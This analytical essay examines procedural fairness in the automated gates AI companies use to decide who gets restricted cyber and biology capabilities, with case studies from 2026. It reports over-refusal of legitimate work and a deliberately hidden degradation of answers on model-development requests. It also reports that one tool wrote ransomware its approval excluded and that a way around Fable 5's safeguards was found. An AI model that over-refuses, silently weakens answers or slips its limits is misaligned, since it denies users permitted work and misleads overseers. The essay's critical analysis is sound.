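# Procedural fairness when automated systems decide who may use powerful AI

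## What does it mean for an automated system to decide who may use powerful AI, and what would make the decision fair?

Procedural fairness concerns how an authority reaches a decision about a person: what it tells her, whether she can answer, who decides, and what record remains. Courts and philosophers developed the idea mainly with governments in mind, because governments can take away a person's liberty, licence or income. It now also matters for AI companies, which use software to decide who may use their most capable models for work in computer security and biology. An access gate is any automated step that decides whether a person or organization may use an AI model or one of its capabilities.

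Suppose a woman runs a two-person security firm. A regional hospital hires her to test the website where its patients see their records, and gives her a signed letter authorizing the test. She finds an old flaw in the login page and asks an AI model to write a short program to confirm whether an intruder could exploit it. A classifier, a model that scores requests or accounts for signs of prohibited or dangerous use, flags her request. Her conversation moves to a less capable fallback model, which explains the flaw only in general terms. She still needs the program, so she rewords the request and sends it again five or six times over an afternoon. Two days later, with the flaw still unfixed, she cannot log in. She gets a message that the company has suspended her account for breaking its usage policy, with a link to an appeal form. She does not know which request caused the suspension, which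 rule she broke, or whether a person has reviewed her case.

The first half of the story closely resembles a real case. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options. Helton does red-team work, which means attacking an organization's systems with its permission to test them, but this was a fairly ordinary question about code. The tool refused with a message that gave a category ("violative cyber content"), suggested switching to an older model, and linked to a form for security professionals. Helton filled in the form and was approved a few days later.

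### The kinds of access gate

The tester had passed some checks before she typed anything. Eligibility rules restrict access by age, location, payment plan or type of customer, which software can check without any evidence of what the customer intends. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires individuals who apply to its cybersecurity access program to be at least 18, and Anthropic may ban an account created from an unsupported location.

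Identity verification ties an account to a real person or organization. An individual who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) needs a physical photo ID, and the company may also ask for a live selfie. Identity is only part of what the company wants to know. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for how models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists borrowed credentials, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to this kind of access control.

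Tiered approval is meant to take an applicant's purpose into account. In a trusted-access program, a company loosens its safeguards for applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked, and it requires stronger proof before it permits riskier work. To get Anthropic's tier for exploit development, a small security testing firm with no accreditation or public track record needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with certifications in offensive security. A two-person firm would not qualify if one person did the bookkeeping, because it would have only one tester.

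Classifiers act later, while the person is working, and may block a request, delay it or reroute it to a fallback model. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Fable 5 and 5.1 models, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. On some of its models, OpenAI responds to a high volume of risky-looking requests by running extra checks on everything the account sends, whatever the subject, and more such requests prolong the checks. Both companies advise users to revise a blocked request and try again. A legitimate user who follows this advice and keeps failing, like the tester who spent an afternoon rewording, could well be building up the pattern that leads to action against her account.

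An account ban shuts a person out of everything, including work that no classifier would have flagged. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, counting violations of every kind, not only those involving cyberattacks or biology. Temporary suspensions are milder but can affect other people. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organization may lose access when suspicious traffic passes a threshold if it does not give each of its end users a separate identifier.

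Companies build these gates because much of this work is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. A thief could use the same program that the tester asked for. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the useful skills of Anthropic's Fable 5 could also help people build cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, and Anthropic describes the possible damage as catastrophic. Companies also don't wait for proof of danger. When OpenAI first activated its safeguards for models with "High" cybersecurity capability, it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but it acted because it could not rule that out.

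Legitimate users bear much of the burden of this caution. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder. Anthropic calls its blocks "intentionally broad" and recommends against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research, because the classifiers block a large fraction of dual-use questions in fields such as virology and drug design.

### A fair procedure and a correct outcome

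The tester complains that the company made the wrong decision and that it used an unfair procedure. The second complaint would be valid even if the decision were right. If the account had belonged to a thief with a forged letter, suspending it would have been correct, but the company would still have given no reasons and heard no reply. If the company had instead read the tester's letter, phoned the hospital, found nobody there who knew about the test, and explained its doubts to her before refusing, its decision would have been wrong but its procedure reasonably fair.

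The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* describes three kinds of procedural justice distinguished by the philosopher John Rawls. Perfect procedural justice guarantees the just result, as when the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice and so cuts evenly. In pure procedural justice, no right answer exists apart from the procedure, as when a coin toss decides which team starts. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice, because the defendant either did it or did not, and no form of trial is certain to find out. Access gates resemble trials because someone seeking access either means harm or does not, and no identity check or classifier will always discover which. Some errors will remain however good the software becomes, so it matters how the company treats the people affected by them.

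In 1975 Henry Friendly, a US appeals judge, drew up a well-known list of what a fair procedure contains, which Ballotpedia reproduces. It includes an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, a chance to argue against the action, and a record. Justia's summary of US constitutional law, *Procedural Due Process Civil*, treats notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal as the core requirements. The Constitution imposes these duties on governments and not on private companies as such, but the same terms are useful for judging both.

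Notice means telling a person that a decision has been made about her, on what grounds, and how to contest it. It protects her from losses she cannot understand or act on in time. The notice's statement of reasons gives the rule and facts the decision relied on, which protects her from arbitrary decisions and from having to guess at the charge when she appeals. The invented tester received only a partial notice, with an outcome and a form but no reasons beyond the name of a policy.

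A chance to answer lets the affected person give the decider her own facts and arguments, which protects against decisions made on incomplete evidence. Here the missing evidence is the hospital's letter, which no classifier saw. The chance normally comes before the loss, but US courts have allowed governments to act first and hold the hearing later when delay would endanger the public. GPO's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), the official annotated text, gives the seizure of contaminated food as an example. An answer that comes after the decision is usually an appeal, a request that someone with the power to change the decision review it. Not every complaint channel is an appeal. OpenAI uses the thumbs-down button to improve its systems, but pressing it does not immediately lift the checks on an account. A refused applicant to Anthropic's program may reapply after seven days, but the new application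 does not necessarily lead to a review of the old one.

An impartial decider has no stake in the result and no commitment to the first answer, which protects against prejudgment. Justia describes a state board of self-employed optometrists that brought misconduct proceedings against optometrists who worked for corporations. The board members stood to gain business if they found against these competitors, and the US Supreme Court held that this disqualified them. The case is less clear for an AI company that writes the rules, runs the classifier and hears the appeal, because US law does not treat investigating and judging in one body as a violation in itself.

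The burden of proof determines which side must establish the facts, and therefore which side loses if they remain unclear. A settled rule protects people from having doubts resolved against them without anyone saying so. In trusted-access programs, the applicant has the burden. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It is less clear who has the burden in a suspension. If the company suspects the tester of planning an attack, either the company must show that she was or she must show that she wasn't, and she can't tell which from the message she received.

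Finally, a reviewable record lets someone else check the decision, and protects against untraceable errors and reasons made up afterwards. For an automated decision, this means an audit trail, which stores the inputs, system version, score and rule needed to reconstruct what happened. The version matters because companies keep changing their classifiers. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, and a reviewer who reran an older request on the new version might get a different result and learn nothing about the original decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model or system when the reasoning in a case depends on it.

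### Why procedure matters

Writers usually defend fair procedure on grounds of accuracy, respect for the person and legitimacy. All three appear in some form in *Osborn v Parole Board*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court case about when prisoners should have an oral hearing. Lower-court judges had treated better decisions as the purpose of fair procedure. *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, from Administrative Law Matters, explains that Lord Reed agreed that fair procedure improves decisions, because it brings relevant information to the decision-maker and tests it, but he thought this account was incomplete.

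Accuracy is the easiest justification for safeguards to apply to access gates. For example, reading the hospital's letter might have settled the tester's case. But accuracy is also the least reliable justification for any particular safeguard, because if a classifier made fewer mistakes than a human reviewer, accuracy alone would favor dropping the reviewer.

Fair procedures also show respect, and this reason for them does not depend on error rates in the same way. Lord Reed argues that a person who has no say in an important decision about herself is likely to feel a sense of injustice, and that fair procedures respect her dignity by letting her take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a just procedure should not force people to reveal personal information that they find humiliating, which bears on how much information an identity check may require. Losing a software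 subscription is far less serious than staying in prison, and the claim to a hearing is weaker when the stakes are lower. But the stakes are not trivial for a tester or a biologist whose livelihood has come to depend on these models.

Legitimacy is about whether people accept a decision, and the authority behind it, as rightful. The social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler concluded in 1988 that people often care more about being treated fairly by an institution than about the outcome. Tyler later argued that acceptance depends on whether people feel they were heard, treated neutrally and respectfully, and given explanations they could follow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* applies his account to AI. Perceived unfairness also has practical consequences. Lord Reed cited research in which prisoners who thought the parole board's procedures unfair became angry and despairing, which affected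 their motivation and their respect for authority. A security tester who felt the same way might take her work to a model with fewer safeguards.

However, acceptance alone is a poor test, because people might for a while accept a courteous appeal process that never changes anything. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that appeals without access to the record or visible remedies teach the public that process is "a performance". Lord Reed's third ground, the rule of law, is more demanding than acceptance. Listening to people who have something relevant to say helps keep decisions in line with the rules that are supposed to govern them, which for an AI company would include its own published policies.

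### Two ways of being wrong

A wrongful refusal (a false positive, in statistical terms) is a refusal, restriction or ban applied to a legitimate user. A wrongful approval (a false negative) gives access to someone who will misuse it. Loosening a check tends to reduce wrongful refusals and increase wrongful approvals, and tightening it does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both at once, which is one reason to let people submit it. Helton's experience touches on both errors. The tool refused a routine question, then wrote ransomware at Helton's request after an approval that expressly excluded it. Helton was testing the limits, not attacking anyone, but a criminal who passed the same check would presumably have had the same result.

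Wrongful refusals are more likely to come to light than wrongful approvals, because the people refused can complain. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. Those figures leave out people who gave up or never found the form, and they don't show how many of the rejected appeals deserved to succeed. A wrongful approval may stay hidden unless someone traces an attack back to the account.

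How much a flag proves depends on the base rate, the share of all users or requests that are malicious. When that share is very small, even a classifier that is seldom wrong can flag more honest people than dishonest ones, because there are so many more honest people. The base rate is probably higher among people who ask for working exploits than among users in general, so the tester's request is some evidence that she is an attacker, but not enough by itself to show it. OpenAI similarly cautions that seeing one of its safety notices does not in itself mean the company has found a violation.

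Access gates are new, and the companies that run them hold most of the evidence about how they work. Automated benefits systems have left a much fuller public record. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in government, observes that people who lose claims in high-volume government programs often do not know why, what evidence would help them, or how to appeal. The tester is in roughly the same position. The comparison has limits, since a benefits agency is withholding money the claimant may be legally owed, and a mistaken payment does not help anyone build a weapon. But Michigan's unemployment system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Courts and official inquiries later reconstructed how both systems came to make adverse findings against so many people.

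## How do AI companies decide today who gets restricted capabilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold some models' strongest cybersecurity and biology abilities from most customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that a security company's competitive position used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. Sometimes two products differ mainly in who may use them. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos, while Anthropic offers Fable more widely with stronger safeguards.

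The hypothetical security tester could apply to both companies for looser safeguards. Both change their rules often (Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three tiers on October 6, 2026), but in early December 2026 her applications would go roughly as follows.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. Its trusted-access program, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and includes models specialized for cybersecurity. OpenAI says individuals can apply only for Blue. Organizations can apply for either tier, but an administrator has to submit the application.

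An individual must secure her account before she can start OpenAI's identity check. She needs a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security, and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is logging in. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. Securing the account first makes sense because a thief who took over an approved account would also get its looser safeguards.

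These requirements can conflict. Advanced Account Security is not available for enterprise-managed accounts or for accounts on an email domain that an organization has claimed. A user who had held access since April describes this problem in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The user's work address did not qualify, so on the advice of OpenAI Support the user opened a personal account and completed an identity check run by Persona, an outside verification company. The site then showed a message that the user's identity couldn't be verified "or your account is ineligible at this time", with a suggestion to contact support.

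An applicant can often fix an ineligible account by changing a setting or a plan, so it would help her to know which half of that message applied. But OpenAI states that if an account remains ineligible after verification, its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access, or give details about the checks behind the result. She can try again if the site offers another attempt, and support can still help with technical faults, such as a stalled verification page.

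Before approving an applicant who has passed the identity check, OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It does not explain how it weighs these factors or what would satisfy them, and the last one may favor a large security company over a two-person firm. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval, and OpenAI gives no target time for a decision. It may ask an organization about its security capabilities and planned defensive work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organizations, also requires applicants to answer further questions before and after they get access.

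If OpenAI approves the tester, she can use Daybreak on the hospital's website, because the rules allow work on other people's systems with explicit authorization. She cannot pass her access on to the hospital or build it into a product for customers. She also has to turn Daybreak on, because it is off by default. If she forgets, she gets the standard safeguards and might mistake the resulting refusal for a judgment about her work. Blue does not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol; that requires Red.

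### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals and organizations and covers defensive work, including "vulnerability triage and validation". Red Team Access is open only to organizations and covers authorized penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) and exploit development. The tester's request could fall under either tier, because a short program that confirms whether a flaw is real could count as validation or as an exploit.

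To apply for Defense Access, she would verify her identity, describe her work and accept the terms. An organization must also attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials its software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. Anthropic will tighten both requirements on December 15, 2026. It aims to decide these applications in two days.

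Red Team Access requires much more. The organization must attest that it controls its staff's devices, restricts outgoing network traffic and runs background checks. A testing firm must also show that it does this work professionally. One strong credential is enough, such as a recognized testing accreditation or a recent credit in the firm's name for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A small firm with no such credential needs the registration and certified testers described earlier, public information about its services, and either a redacted report, a work contract or a client reference from the past year. In-house teams have a separate list of requirements. Anthropic aims to finish reviews in two weeks but warns that high demand is slowing them.

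Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows at most 25 users, compared with 75 for Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and sets no target time for completing the review.

Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about what counts as evidence. This is a procedural advantage because the tester can judge her chances before she applies and, if refused, compare her documents with the list. But meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic does not promise to tell her which item fell short.

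An approved tester still could not start on the hospital's website, because the first approval covers only "internal use", meaning work on an organization's own systems and some independent research. Work for clients needs a second approval, usually as a managed service, and she can apply for it only after she has the first. Anthropic aims to decide these second applications in about a week. If she needs Red Team Access, the target times for the two approvals total about three weeks, during which the flaw in the patient website may stay open. If Defense Access is enough, they total about nine days. Using the program for a client without the second approval breaks its terms and is grounds for removal. The hospital cannot apply for Red Team Access on her behalf, because Anthropic directs organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

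### Automated checks and human review

The identity checks depend partly on outside companies. When Anthropic uses Persona, Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie, while Anthropic decides how the data may be used and how long it is kept. Anthropic can open the verification records when needed, for example to review an appeal. A reviewer could therefore compare a rejected document with the rules on accepted ID, which exclude student cards, employee badges and temporary paper IDs.

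It is less clear who makes the other decisions. OpenAI says it reviews requests before enabling access, but does not say whether a person reads each one. Anthropic commits to an in-depth review only for Specialized Access. The two-day target for Defense Access is consistent with either a quick human review or a mostly automated one.

Some rules seem to operate automatically once a customer is approved. If an organization that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all of its workspaces lose program access until the number of users comes down. By contrast, Anthropic requires by default that people be able to review the safety flags its software raises on program accounts. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Anthropic's models, does not yet support such reviews, so the program is available there only to organizations exempt from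 data retention.

Human review usually depends on stored data. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program except some exempted organizations, and the default for its Mythos models is 30 days. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not change a customer's retention settings, and customers need separate approval for "zero data retention," under which the company keeps no data. Retention is risky for the tester because her prompts describe an unfixed flaw in a client's system. But if Anthropic suspended her, the stored prompts would be the best evidence of what she had asked for.

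### Users outside the programs

Most people never apply, and they deal only with the classifiers. On Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. The original request may then trigger the classifier again, because it is still in the conversation. If the user turns automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

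Developers who use the models through the API get fallbacks only if they set them up. Otherwise their software receives a refusal, which can include a category such as "cyber". Anthropic may also suggest another model, but only when a fallback was set up and could not run. The category identifies the kind of rule that led to the refusal, but not the words or file that triggered it.

The classifiers' decisions may also depend on who is asking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" among the things the company is using to reduce wrongful refusals, but does not list them. If these signals affect the outcome, two people could send the same request and get different answers without either knowing why.

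Anthropic charges the customer when a biology classifier on Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 blocks a request before the model has produced any output, but it does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. It does not give the rates, so a biologist cannot tell how often researchers pay for mistaken blocks.

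How much protection a block provides depends on what people can do without the restricted model. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that the method had allowed only routine defensive work. Every other model it tested, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. When other models can do the same work, a wrongful refusal burdens the user and does little to stop an attacker, who can switch models.

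OpenAI's guidance for its GPT-5.6 models describes a slower check, during which the user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. If the system withholds the answer, the user sees "This content can't be shown". If a clearly legitimate request keeps failing, OpenAI asks the user to send support the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed.

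Repeated flags can lead to a restriction on the account itself. OpenAI monitors traffic to API models that it rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity, including the specialized models available through Daybreak Red. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and further requests then return the error code cyber_policy. OpenAI doesn't give the thresholds in its guidance, possibly because an attacker could then stay just below them. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

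When an organization identifies its end users separately, OpenAI says it will restrict one of them only after human review and warnings. It does not make the same promise about restricting the whole organization. The tester's business partner could lose access because of requests he never saw. OpenAI has a practical reason to restrict the whole organization when it cannot identify which user made the requests.

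### Programs for biology

Biology has similar programs, but they are mainly for institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organizations to show who they are and that their research fits their institution's mission. They must name someone to oversee access and watch for insider threats, and they must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The terms let OpenAI take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including ending access without a refund, and include no right of appeal.

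OpenAI also has a specialized life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes one access route for organizations with business agreements and another for academic labs at US universities. Under a third scheme, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers less restricted services to selected institutions that already have contracts with it. It considers each institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access.

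Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organizations access to its most capable models for internal research and development. No tier of the cybersecurity program lifts Anthropic's biology safeguards, so approval there does not help a biologist.

An independent biologist is therefore worse off than an independent security researcher, who can at least apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports frequent blocks on ordinary tasks such as debugging code and summarizing results. The block message invited eligible researchers to apply for trusted access, but the user thought the program was hard for individuals to join and perhaps open only in the United States. One complaint does not show how common the problem is. The companies may rely on institutions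 because they can supervise their researchers and answer for their conduct in a way that a lone applicant cannot.

### What the companies promise a refused user

When Anthropic refuses applicants to its cybersecurity program, they keep their ordinary access and any lower tier they qualified for. They must wait seven days to reapply, and Anthropic recommends doing so if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. This advice is more useful to applicants who know what was wrong with their first application. Applicants cannot correct an application after submitting it, so even a simple mistake may lead to a refusal and a week's wait. They can download a copy, which would help them show later what they told the company.

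Both companies can also take access away. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw it "in our sole discretion", though only if it sees activity that violates its policies. When an individual loses Daybreak because of a change in her plan or security settings, OpenAI tells her which requirement she no longer meets. She can fix the problem and go through the process again, but OpenAI does not guarantee to restore her access. It applies the same rule to people who lost access through its own technical error.

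A customer restricted under the API rules can contact support if she needs access back before the seven-day period ends. OpenAI sets no deadline for a reply, so the restriction may end before support answers.

Banned accounts have separate procedures. To challenge a ban, an Anthropic user logs in to the banned account and fills out a form for the company's Safeguards team. A member of an organization that is on hold can click a button to request a review, and a user who has received a warning can contest it by email. Anthropic gives no deadline for its replies to any of these, which it warns are taking longer than normal.

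OpenAI's warning emails include an appeal link, and people who cannot open the email can use a general appeal form. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists what an appeal should include. Much of the list, such as the dates of a suspected break-in and details of unauthorized card charges, seems intended for people whose accounts were hacked. The tester would have to put the hospital's letter under "any relevant context", without knowing which of her requests she needed to explain. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible".

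None of the three programs with detailed published rules commits the company to explaining why it refused an application.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | On-screen message after a failed identity check; notice when access ends | Email with a decision or a request for more information; status shown online | No commitment in the terms |
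| Reasons | No details of failed checks; notices about plan or security changes name the unmet requirement | No commitment to give reasons for a refusal | No commitment to give reasons |
| Human review | Application review, with no statement that a person conducts it | In-depth review for Specialized Access; human review of safety flags by default | No commitment in the terms |
| Appeal | Support cannot override a failed verification; a retry is sometimes possible | No appeal described; new application after seven days | No appeal described |
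| Deadline | No target time | Two days for Defense Access; two weeks for Red Team Access, currently longer; none for Specialized Access | No target time |
| Published error rates | None in the program rules | None in the program rules | None in the program rules |

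## What mistakes have these systems made, and how were they put right?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish no error rates in their program rules, so most of what outsiders know about the mistakes comes from cases that became public in 2026. The companies admitted some of these mistakes. For others, the only account comes from the affected user, usually writing under a pseudonym on a forum, and the company has disputed it or not responded. A company's admission is better evidence of a mistake than a user's account, but it rarely includes how many people were harmed.

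### GPT-5.3-Codex, February

In February OpenAI sent some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, its new programming model, to the older GPT-5.2 when a classifier detected signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity. Users saw no notice of the switch. On the afternoon of February 12, one paying customer noticed that the tool had become much slower, turned on detailed logging, and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. The customer then asked whether others had seen the same thing in a post on the forum Hacker News titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

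OpenAI acknowledged the gap. In a passage that a user copied into the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company said it planned to add notifications to every version of Codex and directed people who wanted the model back to its identity check. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described the notices on April 30, so the silent rerouting lasted at most eleven weeks after the customer found it. The customer later wrote that the rerouting had returned even after they verified their identity.

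The customer did not describe the work, so the flag may or may not have been a mistake. Vaughan collects clearer examples, including a user whom the classifier flagged during routine changes to a program's interface. OpenAI thanked the user and said the report would help tune the classifier. That might help future users, but it was not a review of this user's case. OpenAI had also warned that its safeguards might affect developers doing security work while the company calibrated them. But users could not tell from a general warning which answers came from the weaker model, and anyone who did not know about a restriction could not appeal it. No count of the people affected seems to be public.

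### Claude Fable 5, June

Anthropic deliberately hid a restriction in Claude Fable 5. When a request was about developing frontier language models, for example how to build the infrastructure to train one, Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness without switching to a fallback model. The user still got an answer from Fable 5, but a worse one than it could have given.

Anthropic did not tell individual users, but it disclosed the practice in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on June 10. People could therefore start criticizing the change even if no affected user had noticed it. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

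Anthropic corrected the mistake quickly. It told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. In a June 11 statement, which Willison reproduced, it promised that flagged requests would visibly move to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the company needs time to make the safeguard robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower, with "very few false positives". If so, secrecy spared some legitimate users a refusal. But it also made the claim about false positives almost impossible for outsiders to check, because the people best placed to report a mistake did not know one had happened. A researcher might also have drawn conclusions from an answer without knowing it had been deliberately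 weakened.

Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept the restriction. It argued that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, though a person can work on training infrastructure without building a competitor. The new notices covered later requests. Anyone who had already received a weakened answer would have found out only if Anthropic had checked its records and told them.

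### OpenAI's suspensions, June

On June 5 OpenAI admitted on its status page that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It did not say how many accounts were affected or what caused the issue, so there is no evidence that a safety classifier was at fault.

Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves a timestamped copy of the page's history. OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC, mentioned wrongful suspensions at 15:19, and declared the problem resolved at 16:09. Three hours later it again reported that it was working on lost subscriptions and credits, and at 21:19 it said it was finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began investigating, and said it had restored the accounts and emailed their owners. OpenAI handled this better than most of the year's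 cases, because it looked for affected people itself and kept working after it first declared the problem resolved.

Some users say that OpenAI's fix missed them. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, the student Kanon0917 reported being banned at 17:53 UTC on June 5, nearly two hours after OpenAI first declared the problem resolved, and sending emails that went unanswered for days. The timing suggests that the ban was connected to the problem but does not prove it, since OpenAI presumably bans accounts for ordinary reasons every day.

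Madbaron (2026) makes a more troubling complaint in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*. Madbaron appealed immediately and got what looked like an automatic rejection. According to Madbaron, OpenAI then restored the accounts of people who had waited, but would not reconsider anyone whose appeal it had already rejected. If this is right, the users who appealed soonest did worst, because a rule meant to end disputes also kept in place decisions that the company had since found to be faulty. Madbaron quotes support as replying that the outcome was frustrating "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place".

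OpenAI disputes the story. A staff member replied that the ban came a day before the mass suspension, that a specialized team had reviewed the case manually, and that the decision was final. Madbaron thought the mass ban had "probably" happened on a Thursday, and June 5 was a Friday, which fits OpenAI's version slightly better. But the staff member had earlier misdated the mass suspension to July 5, and outsiders cannot see the records that would show which account is right.

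It is similarly unclear whether two paying users lost their whole accounts by mistake on June 25. In *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), OpenAI admitted that subscriptions were wrongly cancelled that day and reported a full recovery about ten hours later. One of the banned users, cucumberEl, reported in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* that several appeals had received only automated replies. The other, onect (2026), reported in *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* that no reply had come. OpenAI's admission does not cover bans, so the shared date is weak evidence that these were mistakes too.

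### Daybreak Blue, August

On August 19, several people who had passed OpenAI's checks for Daybreak Blue found that they no longer had access. One had held it for more than a month, another for a day. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, they said they had received no warning, and the site now invited them to start verification as if they had never applied. After comparing their experiences, they concluded that they probably had the same problem. OpenAI staff then confirmed that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users" and said the company had emailed those users instructions for verifying again.

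OpenAI wrote on its help page, "This was our error", but users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of success. Several said the new check failed, and two reported that the site blocked further attempts after the third. One user wrote that support confirmed the technical issue and recommended reapplying, but then said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new refusal. In the August version of the help page, OpenAI admitted its mistake but also said that verification "does not support retries or appeals". It has since begun to allow another attempt in some cases.

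OpenAI said that it had fixed a technical fault in how it verified people and had withdrawn access from the individual accounts involved, but its wording left unclear what the fault was. The fault may have let in people who never met the requirements, in which case OpenAI had good reason to ask for new proof. If it instead erased valid approvals, OpenAI made users prove their eligibility again because of its own mistake. A user who failed the second check could not tell which had happened, and so could not judge whether the refusal was a correction or another error.

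Other applicants suspected that the system had recorded their results incorrectly. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher whom Anthropic had approved for its own program reported repeatedly failing OpenAI's verification, although Persona's identity check seemed to succeed. A colleague on the same team passed after several tries on different devices. That looks more like a technical fault than a judgment about risk, but the researcher could not confirm this.

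Another applicant, who posted in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, saved the data exchanged with OpenAI's site during the check. The data showed that the account and plan were eligible but the verification had failed. The applicant accepted that the failure might be genuine and asked only whether OpenAI's record matched Persona's result. Support replied several times that it could not override decisions or disclose reasons. The applicant had asked for neither, and OpenAI could have compared the two records without revealing how it assesses risk.

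### Log4j, October and November

OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j on October 23 for "cyber abuse", two days after the researcher published a reverse-engineering analysis of the software in a 2025 Samsung television. This timeline comes from *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which also reports that log4j lost a balance of about $500. The notice gave only the category of misconduct, so log4j had to guess which work had caused the ban. Log4j denied ever using OpenAI's models to find malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits.

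Log4j complained publicly, and prominent programmers criticized the AI companies' restrictions. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that on October 26 the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni called such blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. On November 3, 11 days after the ban, OpenAI restored the account and apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. According to 凤凰网, the email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy, so an engineer's social media post was the only notice other users had that this work was allowed.

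There were probably other cases. Gogineni referred to more than one block, and Koebler found more Codex users who reported warnings or restrictions after reverse engineering hardware or their own code. It is unclear whether OpenAI looked for other cases. Koebler thinks large companies use the restrictions to protect one another from customers who want control of their own devices. In OpenAI's case at least, the fact that it restored the account fits Gogineni's explanation better than Koebler's.

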